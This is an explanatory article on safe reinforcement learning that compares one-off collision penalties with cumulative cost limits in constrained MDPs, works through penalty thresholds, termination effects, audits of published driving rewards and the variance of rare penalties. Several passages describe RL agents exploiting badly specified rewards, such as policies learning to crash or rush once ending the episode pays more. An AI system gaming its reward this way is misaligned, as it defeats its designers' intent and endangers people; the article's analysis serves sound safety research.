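# One-off collision penalties and cumulative cost limits in safe reinforcement learning

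## What are the two signals, and what exactly differs between them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. Each action receives a numerical score, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. A robot that moves among people and furniture has to learn to avoid danger as well as arrive quickly, and designers have two standard ways to train it to do this. With a penalty, they subtract a large number from the robot's score when it hits something. With a budget, they count every step the robot spends in a dangerous condition, separately from its score, and require the total to stay under a limit.

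One-off collision penalties and cumulative cost limits are better understood as two sets of design choices than as rival methods. A designer can move most of the choices from one set to the other.

### States, actions and returns

At each step of a reinforcement-learning problem, the agent observes a state (for a robot, perhaps its position, its speed and the distances its sensors measure) and picks an action, such as a steering angle. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for picking an action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts. The states, the actions, the chances of moving from one state to another and the rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the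 past that is relevant to what happens next.

An episode is one run from a start to an end, such as reaching the goal, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The agent aims for a high average return, so a good policy may accept a low reward now for higher rewards later. Designers often shrink later rewards with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. The choice of γ matters for safety because it changes how much a future penalty affects the present decision. A penalty of 100 that lies 20 steps ahead counts as about 82 if γ is 0.99, but about 12 if γ is 0.9.

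In symbols, the expected return of a policy is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything chance can do while the agent follows π. The value function, V(s), is the same average for an episode that begins in state s. It measures how good it is to be in that state, given how the agent will behave from there on. In large problems nobody can compute it exactly, so the agent learns an estimate from experience, the critic, and training uses the critic to credit or blame an action whose consequences arrive many steps later.

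For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between a short route and a long one. The short route has a return of 10, whether or not the robot collides. For 5 steps of this route, the robot is close to a hazard, such as a loading bay where forklifts turn, and it collides there on 2% of trips. The long route has a return of 8 and avoids the hazard entirely, so it has no collision risk. Returns are undiscounted (γ = 1).

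These rewards don't depend on the hazard, so an agent that maximises return will always take the short route unless an added signal changes its choice.

### A penalty inside the reward, a cost outside it

A one-off penalty is a single large negative reward given when a bad event such as a collision happens. At the fork, the agent would receive it on about 2 of every 100 short trips. On the other 98, the rewards would be exactly the same as if the loading bay were empty.

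A per-step cost is a number, often 1, that the environment enters in a separate record for every step the agent spends in a dangerous condition. If the condition is being near the hazard, every short trip has a total cost of 5, whether or not the agent collides, and every long trip has a total cost of 0.

Adding up costs the way one adds up rewards gives the cumulative cost of a policy,

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

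The designer then picks a cost limit, d, and the problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose cumulative cost is no more than the limit d. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) compares two policies under a limit of 8. The first has a return of 90 and a cumulative cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cumulative cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first, but the CMDP rules it out for exceeding the limit and selects the second. Because J_C is an average over episodes, a policy can respect the limit even if some of its episodes exceed it.

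A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) trains an industrial arm with three costs: 1 when the arm's body collides, 1 when its tip moves faster than half a metre per second, and 1 when a joint turns too fast. It keeps the discounted sum of each cost below a separate threshold. A cost can also have its own discount factor, separate from the reward's, as in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026).

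The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) predates deep learning. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), describes a controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits Altman with introducing the CMDP and calls it the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning. The idea is somewhat older. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) counts additional constraints among the main elements of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes.

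In a CMDP, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that makes a definite choice in each state. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a blend of actions can meet the limits exactly, while a definite choice might break one of them.

### One system that uses both

The two signals can differ greatly, and one system can use both. For example, Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, trained simulated robots to reach distant goals among fixed obstacles. One robot was a car with a laser range-finder that drove through narrow corridors on maps 40 metres square.

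The car receives a reward of −1 at every step, which encourages it to arrive quickly. A collision adds −100 (−1 times a weight of 100) and ends the episode. According to the paper, some earlier goal-reaching methods let the agent hit an obstacle and continue, with no penalty beyond the usual −1 per step.

The agent also incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which the nearest obstacle is within 0.3 metres. The limit on the discounted sum of these costs is 3.0. The training algorithm keeps two critics, one for reward and one for cost. It multiplies the estimated cost by a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the estimate exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

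Suppose the car drives along a corridor for ten steps, 0.2 metres from the wall, and then reaches its goal. It receives no collision penalty, but it accumulates a cost of 10 before discounting, against a limit of 3. Now suppose it drives straight at a wall and spends only two steps inside the 0.3-metre band before it hits. That trip stays within the cost limit, so only the collision penalty counts against it.

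### Four separate choices

The two signals in this system differ in when they fire, where the system records them, how they combine with the reward, and whether the event that triggers them ends the episode. None of these differences is inherent to penalties or constraints in general.

A signal can fire once, at the event, or at every step of a dangerous condition. Researchers call a signal sparse if it is zero almost everywhere and dense if it varies over many steps. This distinction is separate from the one between penalties and costs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has both sparse and dense costs. Some register only a collision with a solid obstacle, and others grow as the robot goes deeper into a hazardous region. Timing changes how much the agent can learn before anything goes wrong. At the fork, a hundred short trips produce about two collisions and exactly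 five hundred steps near the hazard.

Recording collisions separately also makes the results easier to interpret. Once a penalty has gone into the reward, a low return could mean a slow, careful trip or a fast one with a crash, and a separate record distinguishes the two. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argues more broadly for putting the "do"s of behaviour in the reward and the "don't"s in the costs. In its example, a cost for striking a human stays relevant whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. The paper conjectures that this separation improves transfer. It also considers the objection that somebody still has to specify the cost, and that a mistake there produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward does. Its reply is that methods for learning rewards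 from human data can learn costs too. That seems right, though it leaves the specification problem about as hard as it was.

Keeping a separate record does not by itself change what the agent tries to achieve. A designer can log cost with great care and then subtract it from the reward at a constant rate, and the agent will maximise

J(π) − w·J_C(π),

where w is a fixed weight that somebody chose before training. A collision penalty of 100 is a special case: it is a count of collisions with w = 100, which is how Angulo and colleagues write theirs. The alternative is the limit, J_C(π) ≤ d. With a fixed weight, the designer sets the exchange rate between danger and reward and finds out afterwards how much danger the policy accepts. With a limit, the designer sets the amount of danger and training has to find the exchange rate.

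OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, explains the contrast with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In the ordinary approach, someone sets the fine in advance, and reckless driving is profitable if trips pay well enough. In the constrained approach, someone sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Both approaches fine the car for the same sparse event, a collision, and differ only in how they set the fine.

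The usual complaints about penalties are complaints about fixed weights. Bista warns that an agent facing a collision penalty of −100 may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere. Ray and colleagues argue that there is no way to know which weight will give the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. Too small a weight yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent learning anything. They add that even a weight that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not ensure safety during training. Both points would apply equally to a dense cost at a fixed weight, so they don't help decide whether the signal should fire once or at every step.

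The last choice, whether the event ends the episode, is easy to overlook because it is often set in the simulator's code and not in the reward formula. Ending the episode removes all later rewards, which penalizes the agent if those rewards would have been positive and benefits it if they would have been negative. In the system of Angulo and colleagues, for example, a crash also stops the penalty of 1 per step, so the collision penalty has to outweigh the step penalties that the crash avoids. At the fork, the short route gives a reward of 10 either way, so termination has no such side effect there. Termination also stops costs from accumulating, which is why the car that drives straight into the wall can stay under its limit.

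Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars it could not observe. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and without an extra term for proximity to the pillars, the policy collapsed during training to a collision rate of 100%. One plausible reason is that most steps in this task carry a negative reward, so ending the episode early avoids further negative rewards. Hao then let the arm pass through the pillars and made the collision penalty 0.2 for every step spent inside one. Kushwaha and colleagues, by contrast, describe using termination to express a rule that the agent must never break. Any violation leads to a failure state with no exit and carries a heavy penalty.

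Four choices with two options each would give sixteen designs. Only twelve are possible, because a limit needs a separate record: an algorithm can keep a total under d only if it tracks that total. The table shows five designs, including a sparse collision count under a limit and a dense cost inside the reward.

| Design | When it fires | Where the record sits | How it combines with reward | Does the event end the episode? |
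|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty, Bista | Once, at the collision | In the reward | Fixed weight | Either |
| Collision term, Angulo and colleagues | Once, at the collision | In the reward | Fixed weight of 100 | Yes |
| Proximity term, Hao | Every step within 8 cm of a pillar | In the reward | Fixed weight of 1.5 | No |
| Collision fine, OpenAI's car | Once per collision | Apart | Limit on the collision rate | No |
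| Proximity cost, Angulo and colleagues | Every step within 0.3 m of an obstacle | Apart | Limit of 3.0 | No |

Recent systems combine the two signals. *BAP-SRL* (2026), a motion planner for vehicles at intersections, includes a collision term in the reward and also records a sparse cost for each collision. It adds dense risk costs to provide a training signal before a collision happens. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 whenever two agents come closer than a set distance, then compares the average cost over the episode with a threshold. The threshold can be zero, but the algorithm caps the weight it can give to collisions, so some trade-off between collisions and reward remains in practice.

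If someone trained one robot on the collision term of Angulo and colleagues and another on their proximity cost, all four choices would change together, and it would be unclear which one made the robots behave differently. One of Hao's comparisons changes only one choice, by removing the horizontal proximity term and leaving the rest of the reward alone. Both versions keep their penalties in the reward at fixed weights and let the arm continue after a collision, but the penalty begins 8 centimetres outside the pillar's surface in one version and at the surface in the other.

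## How large must a one-off collision penalty be?

A collision penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by taking a risk. Because the agent maximises an average, and most risky trips end without a collision, the penalty usually has to be much larger than the gain. At the fork, let P be the size of the penalty. The short route has a return of 10 and a 2% collision risk, so its expected return becomes

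10 − 0.02P.

The long route still has a return of 8. If P is 50, the short route is worth 9 and the robot keeps taking it. If P is 150, the short route is worth 7 and the robot takes the long one. The two routes are worth the same at P = 100, so the penalty must exceed 100.

More generally, P must exceed the extra return of the risky option divided by its extra collision risk, which here is 2 ÷ 0.02. The rarer the collision, the larger the penalty has to be. If the robot collided on only 1 in 10,000 short trips, P would have to exceed 20,000 to change its choice. The robot would then give up 2 points of return on each of 10,000 trips to prevent one collision, which is sensible if the collision could kill someone but wasteful if it would only scratch the paint.

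The designer also needs to know the risk in advance. A penalty of 150 is enough at a 2% risk, but if the true risk is 1%, the short route is worth 8.5 and the robot takes it.

If a collision on the short route were certain, any penalty above 2 would be enough. Theoretical results are firmest for deterministic cases like this one.

### When a finite penalty guarantees safety

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that under certain conditions some finite penalty makes the best policy completely safe. They begin with a failure set, which contains the states that the agent must never enter, such as every state in which a car touches a wall. An agent can be outside this set and still be certain to enter it. For example, a car five metres from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid hitting the wall. The paper therefore defines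 the viability kernel, the set of all states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever.

The theorem connects two problems. In the constrained problem, the agent looks for the highest return among policies that never fail. In the penalised problem, it may follow any policy but loses p if it enters the failure set. Massiani and colleagues showed that above a finite threshold p\*, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe when started from any state in the kernel and also optimal for the constrained problem.

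All penalties above the threshold lead to the same optimal behaviour. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty p, so its return doesn't depend on p. Raising p lowers only the returns of policies that fail. Once those returns are all below the best safe policy's return, raising p further can't change which policy is best.

To find a sufficient threshold, the proof compares the most attractive way to fail with the least attractive way to stay safe. Suppose that an agent outside the kernel can postpone failure for at most T steps. Until then it can collect at most R_U per step, and when it fails it pays the penalty, which discounting has reduced to γ^T·p. The penalty is large enough if leaving the kernel on these generous terms is still worse than staying inside on the worst terms. Solving for p gives

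p\* = [ R_U·(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

Here R_out is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, R_in is the lowest reward for any action that does, and V_min is the lowest value of the best safe policy across all states in the kernel.

For example, suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the agent earns 1 at every step on its way to failure, and the least favourable safe state has a value of 0. With γ = 0.99 and T = 10, the agent can collect about 10.47 outside the kernel, and the action that takes it out of the kernel adds about 1.01, for a total of 11.48. The penalty comes ten steps later, so discounting reduces it to 90.4% of its full size. Dividing 11.48 by 0.904 gives a penalty threshold of about 12.7.

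| Longest time to failure | Threshold at γ = 0.99 | Threshold at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | about 13 | about 23 |
| 50 steps | about 68 | about 2,150 |

The last figure is so large because of discounting. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 50 steps ahead counts for about half of one per cent of its full value, so it has little effect on a short-sighted agent. Massiani and colleagues therefore conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. For the car heading for the wall, that would mean applying the penalty as soon as braking can no longer prevent the crash, if the designer can identify that moment.

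A smaller penalty than p\* may be enough, since the formula is based on the worst case for every state at once. But in one of the paper's examples, the continuous-time formula gives the exact minimum. A robot drives along a shelf and can fall off one end. It loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, gains 1 per unit of time while falling, and gets nothing once it reaches the far end, so without a penalty, falling would sometimes give it a higher return. If the shelf is 1 unit long, the robot's speed is 0.2 and the time constant of discounting is 1, the penalty must be about 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit of time and about 295 for a fall lasting 5.

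The size of the penalty needed depends on the rest of the reward as much as on the timing. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a simplified satellite that must neither crash into the planet nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When they rewarded only the desired resting position, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could earn that reward while passing through on its way to failure. When they instead subtracted points for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty had to be 136, because some safe manoeuvres now lost a lot of points. A designer who finds that a penalty is too small can therefore raise it and also look for rewards that the agent collects on the way to failure.

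The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that an agent that can no longer avoid failure must fail within some maximum time. It also applies only to exactly optimal policies. A neural network only approximates the values, and an error in its estimate for a dangerous state can distort its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. They also show that the guarantee does not hold when the designer allows some risk.

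Remark 5 covers random choices by the agent and random starting states, but not an environment that is itself random, like the loading bay with its forklifts. Inside the viability kernel, the zero-risk problem is an ordinary MDP, so considering only deterministic policies does not lower the best achievable return, and the best policy does not depend on where episodes start.

Massiani and colleagues expect similar results in random environments if the viability kernel is replaced by the invariance kernel, but they have not proved this. The invariance kernel is a stricter set, from which a policy can avoid failure under any disturbances. The fork satisfies this condition because the long route is always safe, and a finite penalty works there. But how large the penalty must be depends on the probability of a collision, which does not appear in the formula for p\*. Reducing the risk from 2% to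 1 in 10,000, with the same rewards and timing, raises the threshold from 100 to 20,000.

Unlike in the deterministic theorem, a penalty can be too large if no policy is completely safe. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm the agent's performance in this case. Suppose the fork's long route now has a collision risk of 1 in 10,000, and the robot can also refuse the job for a return of 0. The robot takes the long route if P is between about 101 and 80,000. Above 80,000, the long route's expected return is negative, so the robot refuses the job.

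### What ending the episode adds

In the theorem, an agent that fails earns nothing afterwards, just as in a simulator that ends the episode at a collision. Since V(s) is what the agent can expect to earn from state s onwards, a terminal collision there costs it

P + V(s).

When V(s) is positive, the forfeited reward acts as an implicit penalty. Suppose that a collision at the fork ended the trip before the robot had earned any of its return of 10. The short route would then be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02P, or 9.8 − 0.02P, and the explicit penalty needed would fall by the lost return of 10, from 100 to 90.

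Designers have used this effect for years. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, ended an episode when the character's torso or head touched the ground, and gave zero reward for the remaining time. This discouraged falling and improved the training data, which would otherwise have consisted largely of characters struggling on the floor.

The effect reverses when V(s) is negative. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is 50 steps away. Continuing gives a return of −50 and crashing at once gives −P, so crashing gives the higher return whenever P is below 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from continuing is about −39.5, so the threshold falls to about 39.5. The simulated car of Angulo and colleagues has the same step reward and a crash penalty of 100. Without discounting, it would get a higher return by crashing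 at once if its goal were more than 100 steps away.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) established the same dependence on sign for idealised agents, which avoid "death" when rewards are positive and seek it when they are negative. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that an agent can score highly in the video game Breakout when its only reward is 1 point for every step it stays alive. Because the end of an episode can carry this much information, the study removed the end-of-episode signal from its experiments and treated "death" as just another transition.

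*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic problems for algorithms that learn rewards, contains the smallest test of the effect. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. It should keep going if every reward is +1 and end the episode if every reward is −1, even though the two versions differ only by a constant of 2 in each reward. Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when episodes can end early, but not when they all have the same length.

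Recent driving systems rely heavily on ending the episode to deter collisions. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to drive simulated cars through city traffic with a reward based on a single quantity, the percentage of the route completed. A full route earns 100 points. Lesser faults, such as speeding, reduce the points the car earns while they last. A collision ends the episode but carries an explicit penalty of only 1 point. A car that crashes halfway keeps up to 50 points and loses the chance to earn up to 50 more, so nearly all of the deterrent is the lost progress.

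Discounting weakens that deterrent. Jaeger and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, with ten steps per second and training routes 1 kilometre long. At the average speed of 16.4 km/h they measured in testing, the car earns about 0.046 points per step. From the halfway point, all future progress is therefore worth about 4.6 points after discounting, instead of 50. This is still several times the explicit penalty, but small compared with the reward for a full route.

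The planner nevertheless drove much better than earlier reinforcement-learning systems. It scored 64 on a benchmark that multiplies route completion by a reduction for each infraction, against 22 for Roach, an earlier system with a more complex reward. Its rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, against 2.42 for Roach. We can't tell from these figures how much termination contributed, because the two systems also differed in their other reward terms, inputs and amount of training. In a closer comparison of the two rewards, the one based on route completion did worse with batches of 256 samples per update (21 against 34) and much better with batches of 1,024 (38 against 2).

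A hidden penalty works only while the agent still has reward left to earn. Jaeger and colleagues found this problem on nuPlan, a second simulator, in which each run lasts 15 seconds even if the car completes its route earlier. A car that had already collected its 100 points lost nothing by crashing, and the planners learned to rush forward and did less to avoid collisions. To fix this, Jaeger and colleagues added a survival bonus of 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps that the planner stayed in the run, and cut the reward for progress to 40% of its former size. With 50 steps left, a crash then forfeits at least 20 points before discounting, even if the route is complete.

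Other systems combine termination with an explicit penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which trains a driving policy from recorded data, evaluates 3.2 seconds of driving at a time. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole stretch scores −5, and the algorithm excludes any value that would have followed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) trains many cars together, each with its own randomly chosen penalty weight between 0 and 1. A collision with another vehicle ends a car's drive only if its weight is 0.5 or more. Two cars with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 have almost the same explicit penalty for such a collision, but only the second also loses its future rewards.

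### What risks do published driving rewards accept?

A designer can reverse the threshold calculation by starting with a reward function and working out how much danger a perfect optimiser would accept. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) did this for published research on self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications, examined 10 in detail and could calculate the necessary returns for 9.

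They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. People would clearly prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

In most of these cases, the rewards for ordinary driving were far larger than the penalty. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and multiplied collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.00002. On a 1-kilometre route, the car that crashed halfway earned 501 points and the parked car earned none. Another function subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle but added the car's speed in km/h ten times a second, so driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h earned 18,000 points.

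For the two functions that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point. They added a third outcome, a successful trip, and looked for the probability of success, q, at which attempting the trip is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

q × G(success) + (1 − q) × G(crash) = G(parked),

where G is the return of each outcome. One of the two functions was for crossing an intersection. It gave +1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. With Knox and colleagues' assumptions about timing, success was worth 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time ran out −1. The equation gives q ≈ 0.835. A perfect optimiser would therefore cross even with a 16% chance of a crash. Since the crossing was about 20 metres long, that is roughly one collision every 110 metres.

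The stricter of the two functions required about 1 kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues found that none of the nine functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16–17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, a driver could crash about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a teenager and still be acceptable. The estimate is rough because it multiplies an ordinary teenage crash rate by 37 to allow for alcohol. The returns also depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine functions was for a racing game. But errors from these sources would have to be enormous to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

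The problem persists in the reward used by Jaeger and colleagues. By the same undiscounted calculation, it gives 100 points for success, 49 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. The explicit crash penalty is 1, and it would have to exceed 50 for staying parked to score higher than crashing halfway. The reward ranks a flawless trip first, as its designers intended, but it fails when the car has to choose between a dangerous trip and no trip.

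In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a car that adapts to a passenger's preferred driving style, and they published enough numbers for a similar test. The core reward subtracts 3.5 points for each step of unnecessary idling, and an episode ends after 200 steps without progress, so a car that stays parked can lose 700 points. A collision subtracts about 10 to 14 points, including 5 for ending the episode, plus a small amount that depends on the force of impact. Four steps of idling, which take less than half a second, lose the car about as many points as a crash, so a car that could only idle or crash would score highest by crashing immediately.

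The trained cars did not do that, because they could also earn positive rewards by driving. The best configuration completed 57% of its routes on average. A reward that fails this test won't necessarily train an agent to crash on purpose, but it offers no protection in situations where driving safely is difficult and stopping is the sensible choice.

Several other recent reward functions allow a simpler calculation using only the reward for success and the penalty for a collision. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a car-like robot to manoeuvre out of tight spaces, with +500 for escaping and −500 for a crash, chosen so that safety would clearly dominate. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gave +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian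 or cyclist. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving policies, gave +1 for each goal and a collision penalty that grows with speed and a randomly chosen weight. Sisask used a similar penalty, with +0.25 for each waypoint.

The table shows the crash risk at which an attempt is worth as much as doing nothing. It assumes that doing nothing earns 0 and that every attempt ends in success or a crash. For the two systems with random weights, it uses the strictest weight and a speed of 10 metres per second.

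| Reward function | Success | Collision | Break-even crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, vehicle | +25 | −10 | 71% |
| Same, pedestrian or cyclist | +25 | −15 | 62.5% |
| *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* | +500 | −500 | 50% |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* | +1 per goal | −4 | 20% per goal |
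| Sisask | +0.25 per waypoint | −2 | 11% per waypoint |

These percentages are only a guide to the incentives, because they leave out the smaller rewards for speed, comfort and progress, and any future reward that a crash forfeits. Sisask also deliberately varied the weights to put different kinds of drivers on the simulated roads. Still, in this calculation the crash risk that a penalty permits depends only on the ratio between the penalty and the reward for success, so even a penalty of −500 permits a 50% crash risk when success is worth +500.

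### Why not simply use a larger penalty?

One reason to keep the penalty small is that an untrained agent collides often, so a large penalty can teach it not to move. Suppose an untrained robot at the fork collides on half of its trips, whichever route it takes, and gets a return of 0 if it stays put. The short route is worth 10 − 0.5P, so the robot stays put once P exceeds 20. A skilled robot chooses the long route only if P exceeds 100, so any penalty large enough to make it do so would stop the untrained robot from moving.

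Jaeger and colleagues say they keep the explicit penalty small so that, early in training, it does not punish the agent for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that an agent could get stuck this way, but argue that the penalty that describes the task should not depend on how well the agent currently drives, even though the penalty that helps it learn does. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The final policy would then be subject to the full penalty, and the smaller one would be only a training aid.

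This seems the right way to separate the two problems, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They list learning from a properly strict reward as work for others. It will probably be hard. If arriving earns 25 points and the designer will accept at most one collision in 100,000 trips, the collision penalty has to be about 2.5 million points. An agent that drives well enough to satisfy that designer will almost never receive the penalty, and when it does, that one trip will outweigh the rewards from thousands of others.

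## How does an agent learn from a penalty it rarely receives?

A robot receives a collision penalty at the moment of impact, often long after the action that made the impact unavoidable. To learn from the penalty, the robot has to connect it with earlier decisions and experience enough collisions to tell a dangerous decision from an unlucky one. The critic makes the connection, but getting enough collisions is harder because they become rarer as the robot's driving improves.

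### How a critic passes a penalty backwards

After every step, training compares the critic's estimate for the state the agent was in, V(s), with a target. The target is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, s′:

target = r + γV(s′).

Training then moves V(s) towards the target. Suppose a robot repeatedly drives down the same corridor into a wall, receiving a penalty of 100 for each crash and no other rewards. All estimates start at 0, and each update sets an estimate equal to its target. The first crash sets the estimate for the last state before the wall to −100. On the second run, the estimate for the state one step earlier becomes −99 if γ = 0.99. Each further run extends the penalty's effect back by one step. After 51 crashes, the estimate for the state 50 steps before the last one is about −60, or only about −0.5 if γ = 0.9. Practical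 algorithms need fewer crashes because they replay stored steps or compute each target from several steps at once, but discounting weakens the penalty's effect just as much.

The critic averages over possible outcomes, so a one-off penalty lowers its estimate for each earlier state in proportion to the chance of a collision from there. At the fork, 2% of short trips end in a collision, so a penalty of 100 lowers the estimate for the short route by 2. If a forklift then turns towards the robot, and half of such encounters end in a collision, the penalty lowers the estimate for that state by 50. Training can immediately discourage the action that led to that state, even on a trip where the robot avoids a collision.

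In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) plotted the critic's value estimates for a simulated driver whose reward included a collision penalty. They placed the driver at every position around another car travelling at 36 km/h. When the driver was stationary, the estimates were low in front of the other car, which was about to hit it. When the driver was moving faster than the other car, the estimates were low behind that car, which the driver was about to hit. The critic also gave lower values to taking a sharp corner at higher speed. But it had learned from an enormous number of simulated steps, and most agents have far less experience.

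### Why rare penalties need so many episodes

A critic can average only over the collisions that have happened. After 50 short trips, about 36% of robots would not have collided, and their critics would still estimate the short route's value at 10. A robot that collided on its tenth trip would have an average return of 0 at that point. Both estimates are far from the true value of 8.

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains why rarer accidents need a larger penalty. Suppose an accident gives a return of −r and happens with probability p, while every other episode gives a return between −1 and 1. Accidents then lower the expected return by only pr, so r must be much larger than 1/p to hold the accident probability to p. For a target of one accident in a billion episodes, r must be far above a billion.

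A penalty this large makes the return very noisy. The variance of the return R is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the mean square, and the mean can be no further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Therefore

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr².

At the fork, with the threshold penalty of 100, a short trip returns 10 or −90, with a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 × 100² = 196. The standard error of an average over n trips is √(196/n), so the robot needs about 200 trips to estimate the route's value with a standard error of 1. The table repeats the calculation for rarer collisions, each time using the penalty that makes the two routes equal in value.

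| Collision risk per trip | Penalty | Variance of the return | Trips for a standard error of 1 | Expected collisions in those trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 196 | about 200 | about 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | about 40,000 | about 40,000 | about 4 |
| 1 in a billion | 2 billion | about 4 billion | about 4 billion | about 4 |

The robot needs the same number of collisions, four, in every row, but the number of trips it takes to have them grows. Four is a low estimate, since a standard error of 1 gives only a rough value. With a penalty of 150, the short route is worth 7 and the long one 8. The robot needs about 1,800 trips on the short route, with about 35 collisions, to separate these values by two standard errors.

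The noise passes directly into policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms that adjust the policy in proportion to the return. After an episode, the adjustment is

R × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where each ∇log π is the change to the network that makes the chosen action more likely. One crash with a return of −90 pushes down the probability of every action in that episode, including the sensible ones.

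The standard way to reduce this noise is to replace R with R − b, where b is a baseline. This doesn't bias the result, because the terms that b multiplies average to zero. At the fork, a baseline of 8 turns the two possible returns into +2 and −98, and their mean square falls from 260 to 196. No constant can bring it lower, because 196 is the variance. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a penalty of 20,000, the same baseline cuts the mean square by less than 0.2%. A baseline that varies with the state, such as a critic's estimate, helps more. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that estimating the baseline suffers from the same high variance.

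If each episode has probability p of an accident, an agent must sample 1/p episodes on average to have its first one. This sets a minimum for any algorithm that learns from expected return alone. The minimum applies only if accidents are the agent's sole source of information about danger, and a hand-designed dense cost provides another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took safety out of the learning problem. Their learned policy picks what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner that involves no learning then finds the path for the next second that best fits the Desires, rejecting any path that leaves the road or comes close to another car's predicted position at about the same time. The learned policy therefore needs no accident penalty, so its returns stay within a narrow range.

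The evidence for this design is thin. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested it with proprietary software on a merge where cars from two roads cross into each other's lanes, and they call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. The safety guarantee also depends on how well the planner predicts other cars. The idea is still in use, however. PlusAI (2026), a self-driving truck company, describes a system in which a planner trained by reinforcement learning proposes several paths and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one.

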